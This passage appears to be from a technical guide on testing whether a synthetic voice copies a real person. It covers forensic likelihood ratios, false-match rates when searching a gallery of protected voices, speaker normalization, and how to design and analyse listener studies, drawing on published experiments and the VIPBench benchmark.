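where the first sum runs over the same-speaker pairs and the second over the different-speaker pairs. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of exactly 1, and a perfect system would have 0. Here is an invented test with six pairs:

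| True status | Reported ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 100 | 0.01 |
| Same speaker | 20 | 0.07 |
| Same speaker | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| Different speakers | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Different speakers | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Different speakers | 8 | 3.17 |

The average cost is 0.56 for the same-speaker pairs and 1.08 for the different-speaker pairs, so the Cllr is 0.82. If the last ratio had been 80 instead of 8, its cost would be 6.34 and the Cllr would rise to 1.35. That single confident mistake would make the system worse than one that always reports a ratio of 1. The equal error rate doesn't measure the size of that mistake, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

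Harrington, Hughes and Harrison (2025), in *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems*, tested forensic software on mobile phone calls that the British government had collected. They calibrated it on 50 men and tested it on 48 others.

| Method, oldest first | Cllr | Part due to poor calibration | Part due to overlapping scores | Equal error rate |
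|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM-UBM | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 44.5% |
| i-vector | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 23.5% |
| x-vector | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 3.0% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 7.0% |

The two oldest methods model short stretches of sound statistically, without a neural network, and the older of the two was almost useless on these calls. The x-vector system beat the newer ECAPA-TDNN, which usually does better on benchmarks. Harrington and colleagues suspect the narrow frequency range of telephone speech is the reason, but the two systems were also scored differently, with PLDA for the x-vectors and plain cosine similarity for ECAPA-TDNN.

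### Deciding whether a system is good enough for a case

Morrison and colleagues argue that 1 is the only logical cutoff for Cllr, since any well-calibrated system below it provides some information. They also say the test recordings must reflect the relevant population and the conditions of the case, and must come from speakers who weren't used in training or calibration. An examiner who can't obtain such data, or whose system turns out to be poorly calibrated, should stop. The ratio in the case should also be within or close to the range found in the validation test. If the test produced ratios between 1/1,000 and 100, a ratio of 10,000 in the case probably means something has gone wrong.

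Some phoneticians who compare voices by ear and by measurement have proposed testing the human expert's competence instead of relying on statistical validation. Their paper *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) rejects the idea that there is a single acceptable way to show that a method of voice comparison is valid. The current ISO standard on forensic interpretation (2025) covers opinions based directly on human judgement as well as those based on statistical models. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales is broadly compatible with that standard and in places more specific.

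Practice varies even more than the guidance does. ENFSI recommends likelihood ratios, but Yang and colleagues describe two Chinese standards that still sort cases into categories such as "same speaker" and "inconclusive". They also cite an INTERPOL survey with responses from 69 countries, where the most common methods in several regions still relied on inspecting spectrograms (pictures of sound). A statement that a forensic expert found a match can therefore refer to very different kinds of work.

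### Choosing the relevant population

The bottom of the fraction depends on the choice of relevant population. In the example, the examiner might get these results for the same score of 0.55 (the figures are invented):

| Relevant population | Different-source pairs scoring near 0.55 | Likelihood ratio | Probability if the prior is 1 in 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 0.02% | 200 | 25% |
| Women with the same accent | 0.2% | 20 | 3% |
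| Professional actresses with that accent | 0.8% | 5 | 0.8% |

Two random adults often differ in sex and accent, so a high score between them is rare. Women with the same accent sound more alike, and actresses might sound even more alike if casting directors favour a certain kind of voice.

The prior and the ratio have to refer to the same population. If the 600 candidates are all women with the right accent, the correct ratio is 20. Using 200 would count her sex and accent as evidence for her, although everyone on the list shares them. If all 600 are professional actresses, the correct ratio is 5.

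For a generated voice, the choice of comparison population depends on how the developer claims to have made it. If the developer hired someone through a casting call, the population is the people who could plausibly have got the job. An analysis of OpenAI's Sky voice, for instance, used professional actresses. If the model learned from thousands of speakers, the people in the training data are a better choice. Once a developer names the actor it hired, the population can be that one person. The examiner can then compare the generated voice with both the actor's and the complainant's, and it matters much less how common such voices are among women in general.

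### Searching a gallery of protected voices

So far the examiner has compared a voice with one reference speaker. A developer that wants to avoid disputes might instead check every new voice against a protected-voice gallery, a stored set of real people's voices. If the gallery holds 10,000 people and the false match rate is 0.1%, a generated voice that copies nobody will produce an average of 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false matches, so a match in such a search is weak evidence of copying.

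To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, the developer needs a much lower rate per comparison. If the comparisons are independent, the rate *p* has to satisfy

1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.01

which gives a *p* of almost exactly one in a million. The rate of one in 10,000 that NIST requires for authentication would still produce at least one false match for 63% of innocent voices. Even at one in a million, a developer that checks 100 innocent voices makes a million comparisons and should expect about one false match.

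The comparisons are not independent, though, because they all involve the same generated voice. An ordinary-sounding voice may closely resemble hundreds of people in the gallery. If one generated voice in a hundred falsely matched 1,000 people and the other 99 matched nobody, the average would still be 10 false matches per voice, but 99% of voices would have none. A calculation that assumed independence would predict at least one false match for nearly every voice.

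One in a million is still a safe target. The chance of at least one false match can't exceed the expected number of false matches, which is 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, or 1%, even if the comparisons aren't independent. But this limit applies to the average over generated voices, so the developer of an especially ordinary voice could face a higher chance of a false match.

Dependence between comparisons also makes it hard to show that a system's false-match rate is this low. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent comparisons without a false match. Recordings of 2,450 people yield three million pairs, but each person appears in 2,449 of them, so one unusual person can distort thousands of results.

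Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, gives a formula for the loss of information. Let *m* be the number of people, *α* the false match rate, and *κ* the square of the ratio between the standard deviation of people's individual false match rates and their average. The number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative is then

*m*(*m* − 1)/2 ÷ [1 + 2(*m* − 2)*κα*/(1 − *α*)]

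With 1,000 people, a rate of 0.1% and a standard deviation three times the average (so *κ* = 9), the 499,500 pairs are equivalent to only about 26,000 independent comparisons.

Khazem used eight networks to test cutoffs set in the usual way, from all pairs of different identities, on images of things such as products, birds and landmarks. The false match rate was up to 2.87 times the intended rate. A standard safety margin that should have failed for 5% of calibration sets failed for as many as 55%. Results for voices may be better or worse, but developers commonly set voice cutoffs the same way.

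Khazem proposes a test called COVE that ranks scores instead of using a fixed cutoff. It adds the two disputed samples to a calibration set of other identities, scores every possible pair, and accepts the disputed pair as a match only if it ranks high enough. A false-match rate of one in a million requires the disputed pair to rank first among at least a million pairs, which takes 1,413 calibration identities. This guarantee holds on average, for unrelated identities drawn from the same population and recorded in the same way. It does not cover deliberate look-alikes, and comparing a generated voice with human recordings violates its conditions.

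### Why some speakers attract false matches

Errors concentrate on certain people. In 1998, Doddington and colleagues sorted speakers into four types named after animals. Sheep are easy to recognize, while goats are hard to match even to their own recordings. Lambs are people whom others are easily mistaken for, and wolves are people who are easily mistaken for others. With a symmetric score such as cosine similarity, wolves and lambs are the same people.

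The main reason is typicality, since a voice near the middle of the embedding space has many more neighbours than a distinctive one. Sometimes a single neighbour is enough to cause confusion. In the test by Harrington and colleagues, the x-vector system separated 38 of the 48 men perfectly from everyone else. For one of the remaining ten, 8 of the 9 problematic different-speaker comparisons were with the same other man, and for another it was 3 out of 4. A preliminary check suggested that the voices in these pairs were similar, not just the recordings.

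The recordings can also cause poor performance. Eight of the ten men had one recording that matched poorly with their others, for reasons such as background noise, distance from the microphone or a raised voice. One of these men had an equal error rate of 28%, compared with 3% for the whole system. *Exploring individual speaker characteristics within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system* found that poor performance was not well correlated with pitch or voice quality, so neither is a good predictor of which speakers will be difficult to recognize.

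It is less clear whether the difficult people stay the same from one system to the next. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) argues that the animal categories are unstable and depend on a system's settings as well as its users, although its evidence comes from iris scans. Harrington and colleagues found more stability in voices, with a correlation of 0.80 between x-vector's and ECAPA-TDNN's rankings of speakers by difficulty. But both systems had the same training data and processed the same recordings, which probably made the rankings more alike.

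Comparisons that are hard for older systems are also hard for better ones. *Pay Attention to Hard Trials* (2022) used eight older systems to pick out the hardest comparisons in several test sets. A stronger network had equal error rates of 3% to 7% on the full sets and 23% to 34% on the hard comparisons. A complaint about a sound-alike is likely to involve a hard comparison. When Sholokhov and colleagues searched 1,000 speakers of the same sex for the one closest to a given person, their systems accepted the closest match as that person 12% to 28% of the time, even at the strictest of three thresholds.

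A single global cutoff gives different people very different error rates. Suppose strangers' scores against one protected speaker, Anna, average 0.30, while those against Berta, whose voice is more distinctive, average 0.10. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12. At a cutoff of 0.60, about 62 of every 10,000 strangers' voices would falsely match Anna and about 0.16 would falsely match Berta, a 400-fold difference. The average false-match rate, about 0.3%, is half of Anna's rate and about 200 times Berta's.

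Speaker-recognition engineers deal with this by comparing each voice with a cohort, a fixed set of unrelated speakers. In symmetric normalization, or S-norm, the raw score *s* becomes

½ × [ (*s* − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁ + (*s* − *μ*₂)/*σ*₂ ]

where *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the generated voice's scores against the cohort, and *μ*₂ and *σ*₂ are those of the reference speaker. If the cohort resembles the strangers above, a raw score of 0.60 gives 2.5 in the reference speaker's half of the formula for Anna and about 4.2 for Berta. The match with Berta now counts for more, as it should. Khazem notes that normalization alone doesn't guarantee any particular false match rate.

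Correcting the imbalance makes it harder to detect clones of people with ordinary voices. To bring Anna's false match rate down to Berta's, the developer would have to raise the cutoff for Anna to 0.80. A clone of Anna that scored 0.70 would then go undetected.

### When one of the voices is synthetic

Everything above assumes that "same source" has a clear meaning. For two recordings of human speech, it means that one person produced both. A synthetic voice has no speaker, so the phrase could mean that the model copied a short recording of a specific person, learned that person's voice in training, or blended it with many others.

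Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested how ordinary forensic methods perform on synthetic speech. They worked with two of the three examiners who regularly compared speakers in Czech criminal cases. One examiner used the usual software to compare 20 recordings based on four public figures with a separate genuine recording of each person. The examiner knew that some recordings might be synthetic, but not which ones.

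| Recordings, four of each | Likelihood ratio for the same speaker | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 |
| Cloned with YourTTS, an older open system | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 |
| Cloned with ElevenLabs | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 |
| Genuine, with one ElevenLabs sentence | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 |

The ElevenLabs ratios of 14.9 and 32.7 are misleading if a court wants to know whether the man spoke the words. They favour him over a different human speaker, but a good clone of his voice would produce such ratios too, so they barely help distinguish him from a clone. The recording with the ratio of 32.7 had an average pitch of 114 hertz, compared with 88 in his genuine recording, but the examiner didn't flag it.

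The YourTTS results are the worrying ones for a dispute about copying, because the voices were clones of the four men, yet the lowest ratio favoured a different speaker by about 11 million to one. Relying on software calibrated on human speech would have cleared a developer who had copied the voice. Four speakers are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result fits Kato's finding that one common network missed most clones at a strict cutoff set on real recordings.

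Forensic scientists disagree about how much of their method still applies when a voice may have been cloned. Malinka and colleagues would keep the likelihood ratio for the speaker's identity and report separately on whether the speech is synthetic. If no detector has been validated for the conditions of the case, they would report the speech's origin as inconclusive. Yang and colleagues would add cloning to the comparison wherever it is plausible, as a third explanation alongside the same speaker and a different speaker.

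Studies also disagree about the measurements. *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (2025) applies measurements used in voice comparison, such as vowel resonances, to the different task of telling real speech from synthetic. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025), however, found that clones significantly degrade the speaker-recognition systems that forensic laboratories use, and that one common family of acoustic features can't detect clones reliably across cloning methods. London's Metropolitan Police and the University of York are developing a separate procedure, which Bartle, Boyle and colleagues (2026) describe in *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection*.

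When a person accuses a developer of copying her voice, both sides usually agree that the voice is synthetic, so a detector of synthetic speech doesn't help. The examiner can still use a likelihood ratio if both of its distributions come from synthetic speech. For the numerator, the examiner clones many people with the developer's system, or one like it, and scores each clone against genuine recordings of the person it copies. For the denominator, the examiner repeats the process the developer claims to have followed, for instance by building voices from other actors who fit the same casting call, and scores those voices against the complainant's. The ratio of 20 in the first example would be valid here only if the 4% and the 0.2% came from tests like these.

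## Running a listener study

An examiner has to play a generated voice to listeners to find out whether they believe they are hearing the reference speaker, because similarity scores and likelihood ratios don't show this. The result depends on what the examiner asks, what else the listeners hear, and whether they already know the speaker.

### What to ask

The simplest design is a same-or-different judgment. The listener hears a reference recording and the disputed voice, then says whether the same person spoke in both. Tang and Groh asked, "Are these two clips from the same speaker?" That wording works as long as listeners assume that every voice is human. A listener who suspects that a machine produced one of the clips could truthfully answer "different", however close the likeness. Asking "Do these sound like the same person?" avoids this problem.

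In a similarity rating, listeners score how alike two voices sound, usually on the five-point scale that *TTSDS2* (2025) describes. This suits the film star's complaint, which is about likeness rather than identity. But a single rating often covers several qualities. In *MELD* (2026), it covered voice, speaking style, emotion and audio quality, so a clone that copied the reference recording's hiss could score higher for it. *MimicLM* (2026) used separate ratings for speaker, accent and emotion, and told listeners to disregard audio quality when rating the speaker. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) also separated "same speaker" from "same accent". With separate questions, an examiner can see when a resemblance is mostly a shared accent.

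In a lineup, the listener hears the disputed voice and then several genuine voices, including the reference speaker's, and either picks the match or answers that there is none. In open naming, the listener hears only the disputed voice and says who, if anyone, it sounds like. The researcher should then ask whether the listener believes it really is that person, since a listener can name the target of a parody without being fooled.

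| Design | What it measures | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Same-or-different | Whether two clips pass for one speaker when heard together | Listeners take the voice for the person |
| Similarity rating | How alike two voices sound, even if they clearly belong to different people | Closeness to the recordings, judged by ear |
| Lineup | Whether the voice points to this person rather than to similar speakers | Listeners take the voice for the person; some support for identifiability |
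| Open naming | Whether the voice brings the person to mind without help | Identifiability |

A listener study cannot show that a model learned a voice from its training data, because listeners would respond the same way to a hired sound-alike. Studies that ask listeners to tell unfamiliar voices apart and studies that ask them to recognize a familiar voice also cannot replace each other. *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* describes patients whose brain lesions impaired one or the other of these skills, which suggests that the two tasks draw on partly separate abilities.

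Open naming needs a baseline. If 12 of 100 listeners name a film star after hearing the disputed voice, and 10 of 100 name her after hearing another actress with the same accent, she may simply be the first actress who comes to mind.

### Lineups and the urge to pick someone

Lineups come from police work, where a witness has heard a criminal but not seen him. Guidelines in England and Wales call for nine voices of about a minute each. Pautz, McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying unfamiliar voices*, tested shorter and smaller lineups on 541 listeners. Samples of 15 seconds worked as well as those of 60 seconds, though 30-second samples oddly did worse. When the lineup didn't contain the right man, listeners did no better than chance at rejecting it. If listeners choose at random among the voices and "none of these", an innocent suspect has a 10% chance of being picked from nine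 voices and a 14% chance from six.

Instructions can somewhat reduce how often listeners pick a voice when the speaker is absent. In *Evaluating Earwitness Identification Procedures*, Pautz, Smith and colleagues played a voice to 526 volunteers, gave them another task for five minutes and then tested them with a nine-voice lineup. They told everyone that the speaker "may or may not be present". When he was absent, 85% picked someone. A stronger warning, that a wrong choice could lead to a wrongful conviction in a real case, cut this to 72% or 73%, depending on the procedure. The stronger warning didn't consistently reduce correct choices when he was present.

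Woldan (2025) likewise found that accuracy in a voice lineup reached 55% at most. Those witnesses had to remember a stranger's voice, whereas listeners in a dispute can replay the clips, so they should do better. They may still feel expected to choose someone. An examiner should therefore give some listeners a lineup in which another similar speaker replaces the reference speaker. If 30% pick the reference speaker and 28% pick her replacement, the 30% is little evidence that the AI output resembles her in particular.

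### Control pairs and clips

Suppose 60% of listeners say the disputed voice is the reference speaker's. Whether that is high or low depends on how the same listeners respond to pairs of voices already known to be from the same speaker or from different speakers.

One control is a pair of genuine recordings of the reference speaker, made on different days. People sound different when they laugh, shout or whisper, and Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2018) argue in *Flexible voices* that most experiments on voice identity have removed this variation by using very uniform recordings. As with similarity scores, a pair from a single session would vary too little and bias the test against finding a match.

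Another control pairs the reference speaker with a similar-sounding stranger of the same sex, accent and approximate age. Santos, Kapadia and Feinberg (2025), in *Hearing people speak in different accents biases voice discrimination*, used voice conversion to combine eight speakers' voices with British, Polish and Chinese accents in English. They asked 1,000 people whether pairs of these voices came from the same person. A shared accent raised the share of "same" answers by about ten percentage points, whether or not the underlying voice was the same. If the disputed voice shares the reference speaker's accent and the control voices don't, the accent alone could make listeners answer "same" more often for the disputed voice, which would look like copying.

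Some of the controls should also be synthetic. If the disputed voice is the only artificial one, listeners may reject it because it sounds artificial. The examiner can use the developer's system, or a similar one, to clone the voices of several strangers who resemble the reference speaker. If the reference speaker gives permission, the examiner can also clone her voice to see how listeners respond to a deliberate copy.

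Clips should be equally long and loud, and their words shouldn't hint at who is speaking. About 15 seconds is reasonable, given the lineup results. Longer clips can help in a naming test, since *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* reports that people identify famous voices more accurately from longer recordings.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Some listeners say "same" whenever they are in doubt, and others say "different". Signal detection theory separates this tendency, called response bias, from sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart. A hit is a "same" answer to a same-speaker pair, and a false alarm is a "same" answer to a different-speaker pair. The measure of sensitivity, d-prime, is

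*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, 16% gives about −1 and 98% gives about 2. A *d′* of 0 means that listeners can't tell the two kinds of pair apart. The bias, or criterion, is

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here a negative *c* means a tendency to say "same". Suppose two panels judge the same disputed voice:

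| Pair | "Same" answers, panel A | "Same" answers, panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Two genuine recordings of the reference speaker | 84% | 98% |
| Reference speaker and a similar stranger | 16% | 50% |
| Reference speaker and the disputed voice | 50% | 84% |

Both panels have a *d′* of about 2, so they are equally good at telling the speakers apart. Panel B says "same" much more readily, with a criterion of about −1 compared with 0 for panel A. Either panel's result could be quoted in a press release, as 84% of listeners hearing the same person in panel B or 50% in panel A. The two results agree, because in each panel the disputed voice is about one standard deviation above the similar stranger and one below the genuine recordings.

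The formula doesn't work at 0% or 100%, where *z* is infinite. A common fix is to add half a response to each count, so seven "same" answers out of seven become 7.5 out of 8, or 94%. Values of *d′* are comparable only between studies of the same design, because some tasks are harder than others even with the same voices.

### How often listeners accept a clone

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used nearly all of these controls. They started with recordings of 220 people in the United States, each of whom had answered 32 prompts, some by reading a text and some in their own words. They used each person's answers to the first two prompts to clone their voice with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service, then had each clone speak the words of the original recordings.

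In the identity study, 304 listeners each judged 40 pairs of clips, 30 scripted and 10 unscripted, plus four pairs that checked their attention. The two clips in a pair always contained different words, and nobody told the listeners that some voices were synthetic. To find strangers with similar voices, Barrington and colleagues matched each speaker with the other speaker whose TitaNet embedding was closest. These matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.6.

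| Pair | Median listener's "same" answers | Middle half of listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Two genuine clips of one speaker | 100% | 85.7–100% |
| Genuine clip and clone of the same speaker | 83.3% | 69.2–100% |
| Two clones of one speaker | 100% | 100% |
| Genuine clips of two similar speakers | 11.1% | 0–22.2% |
| Genuine clip and clone of a different speaker | 3.6% | 0–16.7% |
| Clones of two different speakers | 0% | 0–20% |

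The clones usually passed for the people they copied and rarely for anyone else, but they were less convincing than the speakers' own recordings. When both clips were genuine recordings of one speaker, 58.6% of listeners answered "same" every time, compared with 26.6% when one clip was a clone.

These listeners accepted genuine pairs more readily than Tang and Groh's listeners did. One likely reason is that each speaker recorded every answer through the same web application, probably in one sitting. A dispute usually involves recordings from different places and years, so 83.3% may overestimate how often a clone would pass.

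Clips ranged from 0.9 to 52.6 seconds and averaged 5.4. Barrington and colleagues used a regression to find out what else affected the answers. When one of the two clips was a clone, the odds of a "same" answer were about 63% lower. Longer clips drew more "same" answers, and male voices drew more than female ones. According to the paper's text, scripted clips also drew more "same" answers, but the regression table, as labeled, shows the opposite. The table for their other study has the same reversal, so the label is probably wrong in both.

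The regression included only pairs with the same underlying identity. More "same" answers to longer clips could therefore mean that listeners got better at recognizing a speaker, or only that they were more willing to say "same". Distinguishing between these explanations would require the false alarm rate at each clip length, which is how often listeners answered "same" when the speakers were different.

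### Sounding human and sounding like someone

In their other study, Barrington and colleagues played single clips to 300 people and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 67.4% of genuine voices as real and 60.8% of clones as AI-generated. They had no original voice to compare the clones with, so this kind of result doesn't show that clones are perfect copies, though news reports often treat it as evidence that they are.

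*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether synthetic voices sound more human than real ones, as some synthetic faces look more human than real faces. The study used 40 human voices, ElevenLabs clones of the same 40 people, and 40 generic voices that ElevenLabs generated from a choice of sex, age and accent, without copying a specific person. Three groups of 50 British listeners heard different combinations of these voices and classified each voice as human or AI-generated.

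| Voices in the experiment | Human voices called human | Clones called human | Generic voices called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and clones | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Voice clones sounded about as human as real people, but not more so. In the second experiment, *d′* for telling clones from humans was 0.10, not reliably different from zero. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the human and synthetic speech, so listeners lacked some cues they might use elsewhere.

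Neither the 58% nor the 70% shows that the clones sounded like the people they copied. A voice can sound human without resembling anyone the listener knows, as the generic voices sometimes did, and a clone can sound flat and mechanical but still be easy to recognize.

Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, put the two questions to separate groups of 28 and 27 listeners, who rated three-second clips from 0 to 100. Each set of clips included an unlabelled genuine recording and a deliberately bad example, which in the similarity task was a different speaker. ElevenLabs' clones scored about as well as the genuine recordings on both questions. Two open systems' clones of two British speakers sounded less like the originals than their clones of an American did, but no less natural. Three speakers are too few to generalize from, but the result shows that a clone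 can lose likeness without losing naturalness.

When Bakkouche and colleagues reduced the pitch variation in genuine recordings to 30%, listeners also gave those recordings lower similarity ratings. Intonation therefore affects how people judge identity, though speaker embeddings mostly don't capture pitch variation.

A quality check can also distort a result. Bakkouche and colleagues excluded listeners who too often gave the different speaker a score above zero, or gave zero to anything else. This removed nine of the 36 people in the similarity task. In a dispute, such a rule could remove the listeners who find different speakers hard to tell apart, which would make any voice look more distinctive than it is. An attention check should instead use a recorded instruction or two obviously different voices.

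### What familiar listeners hear differently

Listeners compare two strangers' voices by what they can hear in the clips. Someone who knows a voice can also draw on memories of how the speaker sounds in many moods and situations.

In *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception*, Njie, Lavan and McGettigan (2022) asked people to sort clips from the television comedy *Derry Girls* by speaker. People who knew the show did better than people who didn't. Familiarity with Northern Irish accents also helped, but less and not as consistently. In another sorting experiment, *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity*, listeners who knew the voices grouped different people's clips together less often. People who know a speaker only from the screen can therefore still be more sensitive judges than people who don't know the speaker at all.

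Familiar listeners also seem more critical of clones. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* reports an experiment in which 47 people from pairs of friends, and 47 strangers, rated recordings and clones of the friends' voices. The friends found the clones less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or at best about equal. Strangers tended to prefer the clones. Clones got better ratings when the friends thought they were closer to the real voice, so the friends were apparently reacting to errors that strangers couldn't notice.

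In the pilot study *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 17 people compared pairs of voices, some from acquaintances and some from strangers. Listeners responded faster to familiar voices and rated those pairs as less similar (3.56 against 3.93 out of 7), but they were not significantly more accurate. The study used only two familiar and two unfamiliar speakers, so the differences may come from those particular voices.

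Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, gave an animated character the cloned voice of someone its audience knew. The listeners were 17 students of a university lecturer and 65 followers of two online creators. They rated the real person's personality from memory, then rated the character, once with the familiar voice and once with an unfamiliar one. The familiar voice brought the character's ratings closer to the real person's on only a few traits, and not the same ones in both groups.

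In the creators' study, listeners mentioned recognition 17 times in their open comments on the familiar voice. They often noted the likeness and then described what was wrong with it. A clone can therefore bring a person to mind without convincing those who know the voice. But Kuch and colleagues never asked who was speaking, and every listener had just rated the real person, so the comments don't show how many would have recognized the voice unprompted.

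### Whom to put on the panel

Strangers are easy to recruit and have no stake in the outcome. They can show whether two voices sound like the same person when heard together, but not whether anyone would recognize that person. If none of them names a little-known narrator, the study shows that she isn't famous but doesn't show whether people who know her voice would recognize it.

Fans are the natural panel for a public figure, provided that the examiner tests their knowledge of that person. In their study of creators, Kuch and colleagues required participants to give a creator's real and stage names correctly and to have followed the creator's work within the past three months. Only 65 of the 208 people who started the survey met these requirements, finished it and passed the attention checks. Because the knowledge check reveals whom the study is about, an examiner should run it after the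 naming test or hide the person's name among many others.

Colleagues, friends and relatives may be the only people who could recognize a private person's voice, but they are likely to know about the complaint and take sides. Former colleagues or old classmates might be less partisan, though their memories of the voice will have faded. The results should include the number of such listeners, since a 90% recognition rate means little if it comes from ten relatives.

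The person herself can point out a habitual phrase or an odd vowel for the examiner to check. She shouldn't be on the panel, because she knows which voice is in dispute and has an interest in the result. The same applies to the developer's staff and the hired actor.

### Keeping the name out of it

Asking "Doesn't this sound like her?" encourages listeners to say yes. Even a neutral question becomes leading if listeners have already seen a name, a photograph or a film clip, because they then listen for a resemblance to that person instead of considering whom, if anyone, the voice resembles. None of the experiments above measured how much hearing a name beforehand changes the answers, but smaller influences had large effects. The same human recordings sounded human to 81% of listeners in one experiment by Lavan and colleagues and to 62% in another, because the other voices in the set were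 different.

Publicity can bias listeners in the same way, because once a complaint has been in the news, people who name the complainant may be remembering a headline rather than recognizing the voice. An examiner can look for listeners in places where the story got little attention, and ask everyone at the end whether they have heard of a dispute about an AI voice. The examiner should report the results separately for those who have. Listeners who missed the news may also follow the person less closely, so excluding everyone else can make recognition look rarer than it is. Spontaneous comments from before the complaint became public can help, but people who notice a resemblance are more likely to post about it than people who don't.

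### A minimum protocol

Courts have additional requirements for consumer surveys, but any listener study of a disputed voice should include at least these steps:

1. Decide which claim the study will test. Write down the questions, the exclusion rules and the planned analysis before collecting any answers.
2. Choose several clips of the disputed voice and several genuine recordings of the reference speaker from different days. Match their length, loudness and sound quality, and remove any words that give away who is speaking.
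3. Prepare the controls: genuine pairs of the reference speaker, similar strangers with the same accent, clones of such strangers and, if she agrees, a clone of the reference speaker.
4. Recruit strangers and, separately, people who know the voice. With 100 listeners who each give one answer, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and with 400 about five. Several answers from one listener don't count as several listeners.
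5. Start with open naming, before anyone has heard a name or a reference recording. Use control voices as well as the disputed one, and accept "nobody" as an answer.
6. Continue with same-or-different judgments in random order, followed by any similarity ratings. Tell listeners that a pair may or may not come from one person. Whoever runs the session should not know which voice is in dispute.
7. At the end, ask what listeners thought the study was about, whether they recognized anyone and whether they had heard of the dispute.
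8. Report the share of "same" answers for every kind of pair, with *d′* and the criterion, separately for strangers and familiar listeners. Include the number of people excluded and the reasons, and publish the clips if the rights allow it.

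## Checking whether scores and listeners agree

A disputed voice can score high against the reference speaker without convincing listeners, or score low and still convince most of them. To find out how often this happens, researchers need scores and listeners' answers for the same pairs of recordings. Tang and Groh built VIPBench for this purpose. The benchmark contains 124,876 same-or-different judgments by 1,290 listeners on 9,800 pairs.

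### What listeners heard

The speakers were 100 public figures who speak American English, mostly heard in interviews and podcasts. Tang and Groh sorted them into groups of five with the same sex, age bracket and variety of English, such as New York City or Southern. Every pair of different speakers came from the same group, so their voices were at least roughly alike. Listeners compared one fixed reference recording of each speaker with other genuine recordings, with clones from a commercial system called Sonic 3, and with blends of two people's clones.

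| Compared with the reference recording | Pairs | Average share of "same" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 100 | 91% |
| Another recording of the same speaker | 400 | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 400 | 59% |
| A recording of a different speaker | 400 | 26% |
| A clone of a different speaker | 400 | 27% |
| A blend of the speaker's clone and someone else's | 8,100 | 38% |

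On the standard-deviation scale used for *d′*, the clones are 0.87 above the different speakers and 0.27 below the genuine recordings, so the average clone is about three quarters of the way from a different speaker to the real person. Clones varied widely. For some pairs no listener answered "same", and for others every listener did. A majority of listeners answered "different" for 26% of the clone pairs and 17% of the genuine pairs. Each clone pair had only about ten answers, so chance accounts for some of this spread.

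The blends matter to developers who mix several voices to avoid copying any one person. When the reference speaker's voice made up at most a tenth of the blend, listeners answered "same" 24% of the time, about as often as for a different speaker. They answered "same" 37% of the time when it made up roughly half, and 50% when it made up more than nine tenths. Recognition fell gradually as the speaker's proportion shrank, so these results don't suggest a safe proportion.

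Listeners failed to pick the reference speaker's name from a short list in 78% of the trials, so the figures mostly describe how people judge unfamiliar voices. The ten most active listeners supplied 30% of all answers. Removing their answers did not change the networks' ranking, but a few very practised listeners don't represent the general public.

### Why another study found more convincing clones

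In the study by Barrington and colleagues, the median listener accepted 83.3% of clone pairs, compared with an average of 59% in VIPBench, but also accepted genuine pairs more readily. The speakers in that study probably recorded all their clips in one sitting, so its genuine pairs are most like the VIPBench pairs taken from two parts of the same recording, which listeners accepted 91% of the time. Its clones also copied clips from the same sitting as the clips listeners compared them with. In VIPBench, listeners compared each clone with a different recording from the one it copied, so a clone couldn't pass by reproducing the microphone and mood of the recording it copied.

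Barrington's clones may even have done slightly worse than VIPBench's relative to genuine speech. They fell about 17 percentage points below the genuine pairs, compared with 10 in VIPBench, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because one is a median across listeners and the other is an average across pairs. The cloning systems also differed, and neither main experiment used both ElevenLabs and Sonic 3, so the results can't show which of those two clones voices better.

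### The noise ceiling

Tang and Groh tested eleven public models: six speaker-verification networks, four models that learned from unlabelled speech, and the speech recognizer Whisper. They computed the cosine similarity for each pair and correlated it with the share of "same" answers. Resemblyzer had the highest correlation, 0.656. Squaring this gives 0.430, so its scores account for 43% of the variation in listeners' answers.

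No model could account for all the variation in listeners' answers, because the answers are partly a matter of chance. Suppose 60% of all possible listeners would call a pair "same", but only ten people hear it. The standard deviation of the observed share is about 15 percentage points, so a result of 50% or 70% would be ordinary, and it would make a model that correctly predicted 60% look wrong.

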